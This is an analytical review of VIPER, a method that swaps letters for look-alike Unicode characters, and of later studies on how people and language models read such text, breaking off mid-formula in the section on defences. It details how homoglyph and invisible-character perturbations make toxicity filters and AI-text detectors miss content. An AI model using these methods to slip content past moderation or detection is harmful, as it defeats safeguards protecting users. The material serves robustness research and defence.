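# VIPER: Visually Similar Character Substitutions in Text, Read by Language Models and by People

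## What VIPER does and how it decides that two characters look alike

VIPER, short for "Visual Perturber", is a program that replaces characters in a text with others that look similar. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019), Eger, Şahin and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt tested it on language-processing systems of the time. The systems' scores fell by up to 82%, while people could still read the altered text. Three kinds of defence recovered only part of the loss. The researchers, who presented the work at the 2019 conference of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics, wanted to expose this weakness and to argue that language systems should take in what letters look like, as human readers do.

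### Code points and look-alikes

A computer stores each character as a number, called its code point, and a font turns that number into a shape on screen. Unicode gives letters from different scripts different code points even when they match in sound, meaning and appearance, according to *General Structure*, the Unicode Consortium's chapter on the design of the character set. Latin a has the code point 97 and Cyrillic а has 1072, though most fonts draw them alike. Characters that look the same or nearly the same but have different code points are called homoglyphs.

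Software that counts or compares text works on the numbers and misses the resemblance. Di Cristofaro (2025), in *Data interference*, gives a small example from linguistics: the sentence "No matter what, love is love!" with emojis added and "love" spelled in homoglyphs. A reader counts eight units in it. Of three standard programs for analysing text collections, one counted nine and the other two thirteen. (The example mixes two causes, since a single emoji can also consist of several code points.)

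Most language models of 2019 also had no direct information about how characters look. They treated each character as a separate symbol, or gave it a list of random numbers and adjusted the list during training. Eger and colleagues tested what such training produces using ELMo, a language model of the period that builds its representation of a word from the word's characters. They extended it to 30,000 characters, trained it on a corpus of a billion words, and looked up which characters had ended up close together. The neighbours of "e" included é, but also 鈧 and 待. Apart from a few common cases, the neighbours were largely random, and most were Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters because the set contains so many of them.

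That result does not hold for every text model. Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, trained ByT5, a model that reads text as raw bytes, to predict whether people would find an altered word legible. It reached an F1 score (a joint measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.89, against 0.91 for a model that looked at pictures of the words. They suggest that ByT5 learned some visual similarity from web pages where people type 0 for O. Both scores are less impressive than they look, because about 68% of the test words were legible and a program that always answered "legible" would score about 0.81.

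People have long used look-alike characters to write "n00b" and "w!k!p3d!4" for fun, to get insults past moderation filters, and to register web addresses that imitate well-known ones. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the examples of "pаypаl" spelled with two Cyrillic letters and "scope" spelled entirely in Cyrillic.

### The algorithm

Researchers had already made language systems fail by changing characters. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) chose each change using the attacked model's gradients, internal quantities that indicate which swap would increase its error most, and so needed full access to the model. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) made translation systems fail without that access, using swapped, scrambled and mistyped letters, such as "nosie", "iones" and "noide" for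 "noise".

Like the typos, VIPER needs no access to the model it attacks. Unlike them, it keeps every letter in its place and preserves some of its shape. Fully scrambled words, the most damaging of Belinkov and Bisk's alterations, are hard for people to restore. VIPER also needs no linguistic knowledge beyond the single character, so it works without a dictionary, a grammar or a collection of real spelling mistakes. In principle it can therefore be applied to any language or task, although two of the three neighbour schemes that Eger and colleagues built are for the English alphabet.

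VIPER(p, CES) takes two arguments. The perturbation level, p, is a probability between 0 and 1. CES is a character embedding space, meaning any scheme that lists which characters count as neighbours of a given one. For each character in the text, independently and with probability p, VIPER substitutes one of up to 20 nearest neighbours in that space. For example, VIPER(0.4, DCES) replaces four characters in ten on average, using neighbours from the space called DCES.

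Eger and colleagues say in a footnote that the chance of picking a neighbour is proportional to its distance from the original character. Taken literally, this would favour the least similar of the twenty neighbours, so they presumably mean closeness. The difference doesn't affect their main attacks, which use spaces where all the neighbours of a letter count as equally distant.

VIPER also restricts replacements to the first 30,000 Unicode characters, for practical reasons. Unicode has since grown to 172,808 characters, according to the Unicode Consortium's announcement of version 18.0 (2026). The limit includes accented Latin letters and the Greek and Cyrillic alphabets, but excludes characters such as the double-struck mathematical capital 𝔸 (code point 120,120). VIPER therefore samples from only some of the look-alikes a real attacker could use.

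A low value of p changes more of a text than it may seem to. A word of five letters escapes only if all five draws leave it alone, which happens with probability (1 − p)^5. The chance that VIPER hits the word at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^5.

If each character is replaced with probability p, a five-letter word has a 1 − (1 − p)^5 chance of being changed, which is about 41% at p = 0.1 and 92% at p = 0.4. At p = 0.1, a sentence of eight such words has less than a 2% chance of staying unchanged. One changed letter is enough to stop a system that looks up whole words from finding a match, so the share of changed words matters more for such a system than the share of changed characters. Both values of p have been common choices. *On The Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (2022) reports tests at 0.1, for better readability, and at 0.4, for a better chance of fooling the classifier.

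VIPER changes characters without regard to which words matter most to the system under attack. Eger and colleagues considered altering only those words but decided against it, because they differ from task to task and an attacker without access to the system would have to guess them. OpenAttack, a later library of attacks on text classifiers, includes a version of VIPER that produces up to 120 altered copies of a sentence, submits each one to the classifier, and stops at the first that succeeds. If a single random copy fools the classifier 2% of the time, at least one of 120 independent copies will succeed about 91% of the time. A success rate from OpenAttack is therefore not comparable with a figure from the 2019 experiments, which ran VIPER without querying the system under attack.

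### Three lists of neighbours

Everything else depends on the choice of space. Eger and colleagues built three.

The image-based space, ICES, compares pictures of characters. A standard graphics library draws each character on a grid of 24 × 24 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 255. Stacking the rows gives a list of 576 numbers, and two characters are neighbours if their lists have a high cosine similarity. Because the method has no information about what a character stands for, it can turn one letter into another. For example, the Greek capital lambda, Λ, is among the neighbours of A, and h can become b. ICES also replaces digits and punctuation marks. This is a nuisance for readers, who can often guess a damaged letter from the rest of the word but have few clues when a digit in a price or date has changed.

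DCES, the description-based space, compares characters by their official Unicode names, such as LATIN SMALL LETTER A, instead of their pictures. The neighbours of a letter are all characters whose names refer to the same letter in the same case, so à, LATIN SMALL LETTER A WITH GRAVE, is a neighbour of a. This keeps the identity of the letter but not always its look. The Cyrillic и is named CYRILLIC SMALL LETTER I and therefore counts as a neighbour of i, though it looks like a mirrored n. The rule also misses some characters that do look alike. Cyrillic с is a near-perfect double of Latin c, but its name is CYRILLIC SMALL LETTER ES, so DCES leaves it out of the neighbours of c, while a comparison of pictures would put it at or near the top. The two spaces make different kinds of errors, which helps explain why only four or five of a character's 20 neighbours, on average, appear in both.

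The easy space, ECES, is a hand-made table that gives each of the 52 uppercase and lowercase English letters exactly one neighbour. The neighbour is the same letter with a mark above or below it, such as ĉ for c. Digits and punctuation don't change. The typical weakness of ECES is that it is predictable, so anyone who has the table can reverse every change.

VIPER's substitutions must leave the intended letter recognizable, but the reader may notice the swap. An accented ĉ can therefore stand in for c, although it is not a strict homoglyph because the accent is visible. This requirement admits many more characters than the Unicode Consortium's security standard, which is concerned with swaps that readers do not notice. The standard maps each character to a prototype, such as Cyrillic с to Latin c, and treats two strings as confusable if they are identical after the replacement. ĉ and c fail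 this test because the procedure splits ĉ into a c and a separate accent, and keeps the accent.

Eger and colleagues used ECES and DCES for their attacks. ECES represents the mildest case, a change that should hardly trouble a person but may still mislead a machine. DCES gives a harder and more varied test. They kept ICES for defence, where it gives systems information about the shapes of characters. They did not also attack with it because the defender would then have the attacker's exact measure of similarity, which is unrealistic, and because people found ICES text harder to restore than DCES text, which makes it a poor choice for an attacker who wants to be understood. *On The Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* also uses DCES for its main comparison, as the best compromise between attack success and readability.

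### What raw pixels miss

ICES has a further weakness, and it lies in the arithmetic. The cosine similarity of two lists u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v multiplies the lists position by position and adds up the results, and ‖u‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares in u. Only ink in the same position counts as agreement.

Take a grid of 3 × 3 pixels, with 1 for ink and 0 for blank. A vertical bar in the left column gives the list (1,0,0, 1,0,0, 1,0,0). The same bar moved one column to the right gives (0,1,0, 0,1,0, 0,1,0). No position holds a 1 in both, so the similarity is 0, the value for two pictures that have nothing in common. Now add a foot to the left-hand bar to make an L: (1,0,0, 1,0,0, 1,1,1). The bar and the L share three inked pixels, and their similarity is 3/√15, or about 0.77. By this measure an I resembles an L more than it resembles itself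 one pixel over. (Counting blank as 1 and ink as 0 changes the two values to 0.5 and 0.82 but leaves their order alone.)

Resizing a character lowers its similarity score, just as shifting it does. Eger and colleagues acknowledge that ICES gives low similarity to an ordinary s and a small raised ˢ, which any reader takes for the same letter. They suggest that an image-recognition network insensitive to size would do better. Seth and colleagues tried a similar approach, comparing characters using TrOCR, a model trained to recognise printed and handwritten text. This method found mirrored letters and resized ones, such as the degree sign ° for O.

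Raw pixel comparison did better in their trial runs than the arithmetic suggests, however. Before collecting their data, they generated 400 pairs of altered words, each pair from two different similarity models, and ranked the words in each pair by legibility. Words altered by pixel comparison ranked higher in 73% of their pairs, compared with 66% for CLIP, a large model trained on images with captions. TrOCR, which they added later, did about as well as both. The researchers did the ranking themselves, and their images, at 224 × 224 pixels, were far finer than those of ICES. Still, the most likely explanation is that pixel comparison misses many good look-alikes but that those it finds are often good.

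A model can also learn similarity from fonts. Yang, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Character Similarity with Vision Transformers*, trained an image model on the same characters drawn in many typefaces, to place all versions of a character close together and different characters apart. The model therefore has to disregard small changes of position and style, and characters such as O and 0 end up close together although nobody labelled them as a pair. The approach scales to scripts with too many characters for a table like ECES to be practical. Chinese, Japanese and Korean writing together use more than 38,000. In a test on Japanese company names that a scanning program had partly misread, matching by learned similarity found the right company 82% of the time, against 73% for a method that treats all character swaps as equally likely. That test covered only a machine's mistakes,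 though, and human readers may confuse other characters.

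## Whether people can still read the altered text

Seth and colleagues call an altered text legible if a literate person can work out the original words from it. They say this depends on the context, the position of the changes and the reader's background knowledge. A reader may notice every change, or need more time than usual, and still recover the text. Two people may agree that a comment is an insult even if one of them could not make out half of it.

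Researchers who design attacks have often judged legibility themselves. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026), for example, describes a way of altering problems so that language models misread them. To choose a look-alike character, the researchers ask the models whether they recognise it, but decide themselves whether it is easy to read. They note that one of the listed look-alikes for the digit 7 looks quite different from a 7.

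### Noticing a change and agreeing on a label

In *ShamFinder* (2019), a study of look-alike web addresses, 28 people rated how easily they would confuse the characters in 30 pairs from the Unicode Consortium's list of confusable characters. The median score was 4, or "confusing". But some listed look-alikes of u and y are plainly distinct from the ordinary letters, so even a list made to catch deception contains swaps that readers would notice. Words can stay legible even when the substituted characters are easy to tell from the originals, as the accented letters of ECES show.

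People can also recognise a word while processing a substituted digit as a number. In *Is VIRTU4L Larger Than VIR7UAL?*, García-Orza, Comesaña and colleagues showed 35 people two copies of a Spanish word, each with a digit in place of one letter, and asked which copy was in larger type. People answered faster when that copy also contained the larger digit, so they had processed the digits' values even though the task did not require it. In a second experiment, answers also depended on how common the word was, which suggests that people recognised the word at the same time.

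Studies of attacks often set a weaker condition than legibility. In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) define adversarial examples as "label-preserving" changes, which leave the task's correct answer unchanged. If the task is to spot toxic comments, one readable insult may be enough to preserve the label, however garbled the rest. Their benchmark contains ten kinds of attack, from missing vowels to look-alike characters, and they rely on earlier research to assume that people can cope with most of them. For look-alikes they cite the 2019 experiment, but they take their substitutes from a newly trained image model, so the people in that experiment read text with different substitutions.

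### Six people restoring sentences

Eger and colleagues asked six university employees and students, all native or near-native English speakers, to recover the original English sentences from altered versions. The sentences came from the data for two of the machine tests. There were eleven conditions: clean text, ICES and DCES at p = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and ECES at 0.4 and 0.8. Each condition had 60 to 120 sentences, and no participant saw more than 20 from any one condition. One sentence altered with ECES at 0.8 began "Mř. Ĉôffêê iŝ â přôfêssoř".

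The researchers scored each answer by its edit distance from the original, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into the other. They divided this by the length of the longer string:

error = d(answer, original) / max(length of answer, length of original).

Someone who types "stack" for "stock" replaces one of five characters, an error of 20%. The average error over all sentences and participants is roughly the share of characters that people got wrong.

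On average, people recovered at least 93% of characters in every condition, even at p = 0.8. For ICES and DCES, the error rose steadily with p. For ECES, it hardly differed between p = 0.4 and p = 0.8, so the researchers merged the two conditions.

Eger and colleagues suggest two reasons why people found ICES text harder to read than DCES text: ICES swaps some letters for others, and it changes digits and punctuation. Both are plausible, but the experiment can't separate their effects because it didn't include a version of ICES that left the digits alone.

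People restored 75% of ECES sentences exactly, against 72.5% of the clean ones, which they only had to copy. Yet the average character error was slightly higher for ECES. Eger and colleagues attribute the higher error to people often typing the wrong kind of quotation mark, since the clean set happened to contain fewer sentences with quotations. That can't explain why people got fewer clean sentences exactly right, because fewer quotation marks should have made those sentences easier to copy. Chance is a more likely reason, since there were at most 120 clean sentences and a gap of 2.5 percentage points is at most three of them. People made some mistake in more than a quarter of the unaltered sentences, so most of their mistakes on ECES text were probably ordinary copying errors too.

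### How much the 93% figure supports

A recovery rate of 93% per character can still leave mistakes in many words. If errors were independent across characters, about 30% of five-letter words would contain at least one (1 − 0.93^5).

Errors probably cluster, however, because someone who misreads a word tends to get several of its letters wrong. In a sentence of twelve five-letter words, an error rate of 7% means about four wrong letters. The reader gets eight words right if those letters fall in four different words, and eleven if they all fall in one. The published averages are compatible with both patterns.

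The 93% also includes the characters that VIPER left alone, about a fifth of the total at p = 0.8. If people copied those perfectly, an overall error of 7% means that they got nearly 9% of the altered characters wrong. People found ICES somewhat harder than DCES, the space that the researchers used against machines, so the lowest recovery rate presumably belongs to ICES at 0.8. The claim that people are robust to VIPER is therefore well supported for ECES, but it holds only with some loss of accuracy in the strongest conditions.

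Six people from a university are also a narrow sample. They had a good command of English and could use the whole sentence as context. The paper reports no reading times, and a participant who puzzled over a sentence for a minute would get the same score as one who read it at a glance. A child, a second-language learner or someone scrolling through comments might do much worse.

The scores for people and machines also aren't directly comparable, because people restored text while the systems assigned pronunciations, grammatical tags or toxicity labels. Eger and colleagues chose restoration because tagging would have required trained annotators. If anything, the difference probably puts people at a disadvantage, since a reader who misses one letter of a verb loses a point for restoration but can still tell that it is a verb. Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021), in *BERT-Defense*, later scored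 crowd-workers and a program on the same restoration task.

In the 2019 tests, people found ECES text much easier to read than DCES text, but the systems' scores fell almost identically under both. This comparison doesn't require measuring people and systems on a common scale. How hard a character was for people evidently had little to do with how hard it was for those systems.

### Reading speed

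Psychologists have timed people reading similar text, mostly single words. In *Processing visual words with numbers* (Lien, Allen and Martin, 2014), students decided whether a word belonged to a category such as fruit. Some words were normal, and others, such as 4PPL3 for APPLE, had digits in place of 43% of their letters on average. The researchers also recorded the N400, an electrical brain response that grows when a word's meaning does not fit its context. This response was about as strong for words with digits as for normal words, so the 22 students whose data they analysed had understood both. But the students took 41 milliseconds (about 6%) longer over the words with digits and made errors on 8.5% of them, compared with 7.2% of normal words.

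Accents seem to interfere with reading even less. Duñabeitia, Perea and Labusch (2023), in *Rëâdīńg wõrdš wîth ōrńåmêńtš*, tested 44 Spanish speakers on material much like ECES. The marked words had five letters, with marks on about two thirds of them. Most of the marks were foreign to Spanish, as in ãmîgô for amigo. Each word appeared for 750 milliseconds. Participants then saw two letters and chose the one the word had contained. They took 688 milliseconds and were 94.7% accurate after marked words, compared with 690 milliseconds and 96.0% after normal ones.

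The researchers also used invented words such as agimo, and the marks reduced accuracy by about as much as they did for real words. This suggests that letter recognition itself tolerates the marks, because accuracy should have dropped more for invented words if people coped by matching the blurred shape to a word they knew. That tolerance would help explain why ECES text is so easy to restore.

The experiment could not show whether people read the marked words more slowly, though, because every word was visible for the same time and timing started only when the two letters appeared. Duñabeitia and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which a single added accent slowed people down by 7 and 11 milliseconds. These delays are tiny, but they were measured on isolated words with familiar letters under the accents. They are weak evidence about reading a paragraph of DCES text at p = 0.8, where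 a reader may have to work out one word after another.

### Judgements on thousands of words

Seth and colleagues collected a much larger set of human judgements, called LEGIT. They took 7,600 common English words of 4 to 14 letters and replaced some letters in each with look-alikes. Crowd-workers saw two altered versions of the same word, without the original, and clicked on the more legible one. They could instead answer that both were equally legible or that they could read neither. After each of the first two rounds, the researchers adjusted the alterations to make the next comparisons harder. In total, 150 workers gave 30,320 judgements.

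At least two of three workers gave the same answer for 92.7% of the test pairs, and all three did so for 49.1%. If three people chose at random among four options, at least two would agree 62.5% of the time and all three 6.25% of the time, so the agreement is real but less striking than the first figure suggests. Screening also favored agreement, because the researchers removed workers who matched the researchers' own answers on check questions less than 70% of the time. They excluded another 686 people who failed their first quality check, many of them apparently spammers.

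The workers never typed the word they thought they saw, so LEGIT records whether people believed they could read a word, while the 2019 experiment tested whether they could. People can misread a word that they believe they can read. Seth and colleagues give the example of "man" altered to "ban", which looks legible to anyone who doesn't know the original. They left out three-letter words for this reason, but longer words can mislead readers in the same way.

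Seth and colleagues also used the dataset to test whether the amount of change to a word predicts its legibility. They fitted a simple statistical model to the share of letters replaced and each substitute's rank in the list of nearest neighbours. The model reached an F1 score of 0.665 at predicting whether workers would find a word legible. Their results table gives 0.677 for labelling every word legible, so by this measure the model did not improve prediction. An image model trained on the workers' judgements reached 0.905.

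The trained model's advantage over the constant rule is probably smaller than the gap between 0.677 and 0.905 suggests. A score of 0.677 for the constant rule implies that only 51% of the test words were legible, but the trained model's figures in the same table imply about 70%. The 0.81 mentioned earlier is therefore a fairer comparison.

The amount of change does matter. Using the same two numbers to pick the more legible of two versions gave the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for the trained image model. But the choice of substitute characters matters more. Comparing the pixels of the original and altered letters, with only a cut-off fitted to the data, gave an F1 score of 0.845. Even the best model's score fell to 0.726 on words with more than 40% of their letters replaced.

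While comparing attacks on a toxicity classifier, Seth and colleagues observed that DCES text becomes very hard to read when most letters are replaced. They illustrate this with one paragraph in which VIPER was set to replace every character, but the crowd-workers did not rate it. The settings differ from those used in 2019, which may explain why this observation seems to conflict with the recovery rates reported then. At p = 0.8, a five-letter word has a probability of 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, of keeping at least one original letter to help a reader guess the others, whereas at p = 1 no original letters remain. Eger and colleagues attacked machines at levels up to at least 0.9 but tested people only up to 0.8, so their human results do not cover their most extreme attacks.

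Sentence context helps people read altered words, and often lets them fill in a word that is missing altogether. Seth and colleagues based their estimates on words shown alone, so they describe them as a lower bound on legibility in running text.

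## How badly language models fail, from 2019 to 2026

Eger and colleagues attacked systems for four tasks, at levels ranging from single letters to whole comments. They altered only the test text, so the systems had learned from clean text.

### The 2019 attacks

In the pronunciation task, a system receives a spelled word and outputs its sounds. For "wretchedly", the sounds should begin with r because the w is silent. In part-of-speech tagging, the system labels each word with its grammatical class, so it should label the words in "extending its contract" as a verb, a possessive pronoun and a noun. Phrase chunking groups words into phrases, such as the verb phrase "extending" and the noun phrase "its contract". In toxic-comment classification, the system reads a whole comment and can give it any of six labels, such as "obscene", "threat" or "insult".

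The researchers built most of the systems themselves. For pronunciation, tagging and chunking they used recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one element at a time. The tagger and the chunker used word representations from the extended version of ELMo, and the toxicity classifier used the average of those representations over a comment. The researchers also attacked two established taggers, Marmot and the Stanford tagger, and a toxicity classifier built on FastText word vectors. These got worse in much the same way, so the weakness was not limited to systems that used ELMo.

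Each task has its own metric. To put the results on one scale, the researchers divided a system's score at perturbation level p by its score on clean text:

s*(p) = s(p) / s(0).

A relative score of 0.6 means the system performed 60% as well as it did on clean text. The pronunciation metric counts errors, so the relative score uses its inverse.

Under DCES, pronunciation was 40% worse at p = 0.1. All three taggers fell below 60% of their clean scores at p = 0.4, and chunking fell further. Toxicity scores fell least, and were down 30% only at p = 0.9. The largest drop in any condition was 82%, and the paper gives chunking as an example.

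A separate test suggests that the systems relying on ELMo failed because it represented heavily altered text very differently from the original. The researchers altered 1,000 comments with DCES and checked whether ELMo's representation of each original was closer to that of its altered copy or to that of another clean comment picked at random. The altered copy was closer in 98% of cases at p = 0.1, 38% at p = 0.4 and 4% at p = 0.8.

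This also explains why ECES did as much damage as DCES, although people found ECES far easier to read. A system with no information about shapes can't use the close resemblance between ĉ and c, so it treats ĉ as an unfamiliar symbol.

### Why the four tasks cannot be ranked

Tasks about letters seem to suffer most, and tasks about whole texts least. Eger and colleagues suggest this is because changing one letter may be as bad for a pronunciation system as changing a whole word is for a tagger. They also warn that the lowest possible score depends on the metric, which matters a great deal for the toxicity task.

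The toxicity metric, AUCROC, is the probability that a system scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gets 0.5. Suppose a classifier scores 0.95 on clean text. If an attack reduces it to guessing, its relative score is 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, so the largest drop one would expect is about 47%. A 30% drop takes this classifier to 0.665, which is 63% of the way to guessing. Chunking scores can drop further, because F1 can fall almost to zero.

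The pronunciation score can make a good system look more fragile than a bad one because it is the inverse of an error count. A 40% drop in the score means that errors rose by two thirds. For a system that makes half an error per word on clean text, that is only a third of an error more per word. The same increase lowers the score by 14% if the system starts at two errors per word.

### What the attack does to a toxicity filter

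Eger and colleagues also measured each comment's toxicity level, the sum of the probabilities the classifier gave to the six labels. With DCES at p = 0.1, this level fell for 24.1% of toxic comments and rose for 3.2% of non-toxic ones, so the attack is much better at hiding toxicity than at making harmless comments look toxic. But any fall counted as a success, so 24.1% is not the share of toxic comments that would get past a filter.

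VIPER's effect depends heavily on which word it alters. In one example, altering a slur cut the toxicity level from 3.29 to 0.11, while in another, altering only the word "he" left the level almost unchanged. The researchers found that 55% of successful attacks had altered at least one word from their list of 20 offensive words. They don't give the figure for unsuccessful attacks, so it is hard to tell how much the listed words contributed.

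*On The Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* comes closer to the question a moderator would ask, namely how many offensive posts a system still catches. It covers two systems based on BERT, a widely used language model (NULI and vradivchev), a combination of three older neural networks (MIDAS), Google's Perspective service, and a plain list of offensive words. Subtracting the reported drops from the clean figures gives the percentage of offensive tweets that each system caught:

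| System | Clean | DCES, p = 0.1 | DCES, p = 0.4 | ECES, p = 0.1 | ECES, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NULI | 61 | 45 | 6 | 41 | 7 |
| vradivchev | 69 | 39 | 3 | 40 | 6 |
| MIDAS | 66 | 47 | 8 | 45 | 9 |
| Perspective | 68 | 52 | 14 | 53 | 24 |
| Word list | 54 | 34 | 15 | 36 | 6 |

At p = 0.4, DCES cut the average from 64% to 9%, a relative drop of about 85%, compared with the 30% reported in 2019 for a much stronger attack. The data and systems differ, but the metric probably explains much of the gap. AUCROC, the 2019 metric, depends only on how the comments rank by score. If VIPER lowers the scores of toxic and harmless comments alike, the ranking can stay the same while nearly every toxic comment falls below a real filter's cut-off. The 2019 finding that toxicity classification suffers least is therefore weak evidence that a filter would still catch toxic comments.

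The same study also tested its own attack, which replaces whole words and uses a second classifier to choose them. It lowered the systems' scores by at most 33 percentage points on average, less than VIPER did at p = 0.4, even though VIPER picks characters at random. But at that level VIPER makes obvious changes to almost every word.

### RoBERTa, BERT and GPT-3

Newer systems soon replaced those of 2019. They learned from much more text, which could have included accented letters, foreign scripts and spellings such as "n00b".

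Eger and Benz tested RoBERTa, one of the leading models of 2020, on sentence inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. RoBERTa got 90% of clean pairs right. Look-alike characters cut its accuracy to 53% at the low attack level, 35% at the middle level and 34% at the high level. Always giving the same answer would get about 33%.

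The low level changes only about 4% of characters, because it attacks 20% of words and replaces each letter in those words with a probability of 20%. Roughly one five-letter word in seven or eight contains a substitute. Accuracy fell by 37 percentage points. The paper describes the loss as more than 40 points, but that refers to the relative score. Keyboard typos at the same level left RoBERTa at 77%, so unfamiliar characters did much more harm than familiar letters in the wrong place.

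Eger and Benz attribute part of the failure to the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the units a model processes. RoBERTa's tokenizer splits words at unknown characters. This replaces familiar units with rare ones and makes the input longer, sometimes so long that the end of the text no longer fits. In the inference task, sentence pairs are usually short, so the splitting probably matters more than the lost endings. Both may affect long comments. On toxic comments, RoBERTa's AUCROC fell from 0.93 to 0.48 at the high level, which is no better than guessing.

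A tokenizer can also undo an attack. Seth and colleagues ran VIPER against Detoxify, a toxicity classifier based on BERT, and found that ECES had almost no effect. BERT's tokenizer removed the accents, turning "Ťĥâňk ýôŭ" back into "Thank you", so the model received mostly clean text. DCES still did harm, because many of its substitutes are not ordinary letters with a removable mark. The 2019 experiments found that ECES and DCES did nearly equal harm, but that result is specific to the systems tested and can change when a tokenizer removes accents.

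Not every system built on BERT has that protection. NULI and vradivchev both use BERT, yet ECES hurt them about as much as DCES did. The reason isn't clear, but both systems process tweets before passing them to BERT's tokenizer. If that processing deletes unfamiliar characters, the tokenizer can't repair them.

Seth and colleagues then asked GPT-3 to restore altered words, giving it four worked examples. They tested it on 1,000 words from LEGIT that people had marked as legible, and on the same words altered by VIPER using DCES. They counted an answer as correct if it had the same stem as the original, so "walked" would pass for "walking". GPT-3 restored many of the VIPER words but fewer of the LEGIT words. It did about as badly on even lightly altered LEGIT words as on words in which VIPER had replaced every letter.

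This is surprising at first because nobody had checked whether people could read the VIPER words. A likely explanation is that DCES picks many accented letters, which are common in the web text that GPT-3 learned from, while LEGIT draws on more than 100 scripts. GPT-3 seems to have learned the look-alikes that people type rather than a general sense of what letters look like.

ByT5, the model that reads raw bytes, provides weaker evidence on this point than its score suggests. It judged whether a word was legible almost as well as the image model did, but it had first trained on thousands of LEGIT judgements. The test words were different from the training words, but both could contain the same substitute characters, so ByT5 may have learned from those judgements which characters pass for which letters. It was also clearly worse than the image model at choosing the more legible of two altered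 words. It got 76% to 77% right, little better than the simple formula based on the amount of change.

### Large language models in 2025 and 2026

Current language models are far more capable than any of these, but altered text still lowers their accuracy. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made small changes to the questions in six multiple-choice tests. Under the most harmful of their word-level changes, which include typos, split or merged words and extra spaces, GPT-5 lost 9.3 percentage points on average and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5. Open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters lost between 7 and 9.4 points. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and newer models have since replaced both it and Claude Opus 4.5. The changes did not include look-alike characters.

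Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, ran a much harsher test by inserting invisible control characters after every character of an exam question. The question looks normal to a person, but a student who pastes it into a chatbot also pastes the hidden characters, and the tokenizer then splits "the" into six tokens. On school mathematics problems, one insertion per character reduced DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy only from 94.4% to 88.5%. Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, fell from 95.6% to 57.5% even when it reasoned before answering. With three insertions per character, DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved 70.6% of the problems, while Qwen3-30B solved only 2.2%.

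They also tested the effect of splitting words without the added noise. When they fed models clean text one character at a time, Qwen3-32B lost less than 3 points and Llama 3.1 70B about 5. With the invisible characters added, Llama 3.1 70B fell from 93.6% to 10%. This suggests that broken-up words alone are no longer much of an obstacle for large models, which weakens the tokenizer explanation offered for RoBERTa. Models often coped by writing out a clean version of the question first. Telling Qwen3-30B to ignore the meaningless characters raised its accuracy from 57.5% to 72.8%.

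These figures don't measure how well models read VIPER text. Invisible characters leave every original letter in place and in order, so a model can recover the text by ignoring them. VIPER replaces letters, so the model has to know or guess what each substitute stands for.

Models can now use some text that people struggle to read. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) describes early, informal tests with BabelTele, a condensed notation full of abbreviations and symbols. People often found it hard to read directly, but models could answer questions about it and recover details. This is the reverse of the gap in the 2019 experiments, although BabelTele does not rely on look-alike characters.

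The closest recent test of look-alikes is *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, which asked ChatGPT and Gemini to prove or disprove the textbook statement that the product of a nonzero rational number and an irrational number is irrational. Both models still answered correctly when nearly every character had a substitute and the question was, in the researchers' words, "difficult to read even for humans". But the models may have relied more on recognising the question than on reading it. When the researchers deleted the first "rational", which makes the statement false, models put the word back and proved the familiar version.

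The researchers exploited this habit with a well-known puzzle that begins with an 8-gallon jug. They replaced the 8 with a character that looks like a 6, and Gemini still solved the puzzle for 8 gallons. More substitutions sometimes did less harm. When four look-alikes of 7 appeared in one sum, ChatGPT read them all as π and carried the symbol through the calculation correctly. When only one appeared, it read the character as a 1 and solved a different problem.

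The researchers got a wrong answer to all 69 text-only questions they tried, after an average of 1.5 attempts with ChatGPT and 1.7 with Gemini, and with about three altered characters. These figures show that failures are easy to find, but not how often they happen, because the researchers chose characters that the models had failed to identify, reworded questions where necessary and kept trying until the model went wrong. They don't name the model versions. The smallest number of altered characters was zero for both models, so at least one wrong answer apparently needed no look-alike.

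Older models are also still in use. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, reported that the share of AI-written texts caught by a RoBERTa-based detector fell from 100% to 59% when homoglyphs replaced 20% of the characters.

None of these studies from 2025 and 2026 ran VIPER, so they don't update the 2019 scores, and GPT-3 is too old to represent current models. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) may lead to a standard way of making such comparisons. It presents an IBM tool that applies 68 kinds of alteration to text, including homoglyphs, but leaves testing models to a later study.

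## Which defences work, and how far

Developers can defend a language system against look-alike characters by training it on altered text, restoring the text before the system receives it, or giving the system information about the shapes of characters, so that its input for ĉ is close to its input for c. Eger and colleagues call any such defence "shielding". In 2019 they tried all three, and also combined training on altered text with shape information.

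### The 2019 shields

For adversarial training, the researchers ran VIPER on the training data at p = 0.2 and trained the systems on the altered text instead of the clean originals. Higher values of p did not seem to help. The training substitutes came from ICES, the picture-based space. The main test used substitutes from DCES that were new to the systems.

With visual character embeddings, the system receives each character as its ICES list of pixel values. The pronunciation system took these lists directly. The other systems used VELMo ("Visually-informed ELMo"), a version of ELMo that builds its word representations from the fixed lists. The extended ELMo in the unshielded systems is called SELMo ("Standard ELMo").

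Rule-based recovery changes the text without changing the system. It replaces each character that isn't an English letter or punctuation mark with the closest one in ICES that is, so ĉ becomes c. Recovery causes a small loss on clean text, which Eger and colleagues attribute to foreign material in English texts. Taken literally, the rule would also turn digits into letters, which may contribute to the loss.

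They measured the gain from each shield as

Δ = σ(p)/s(0) − s*(p),

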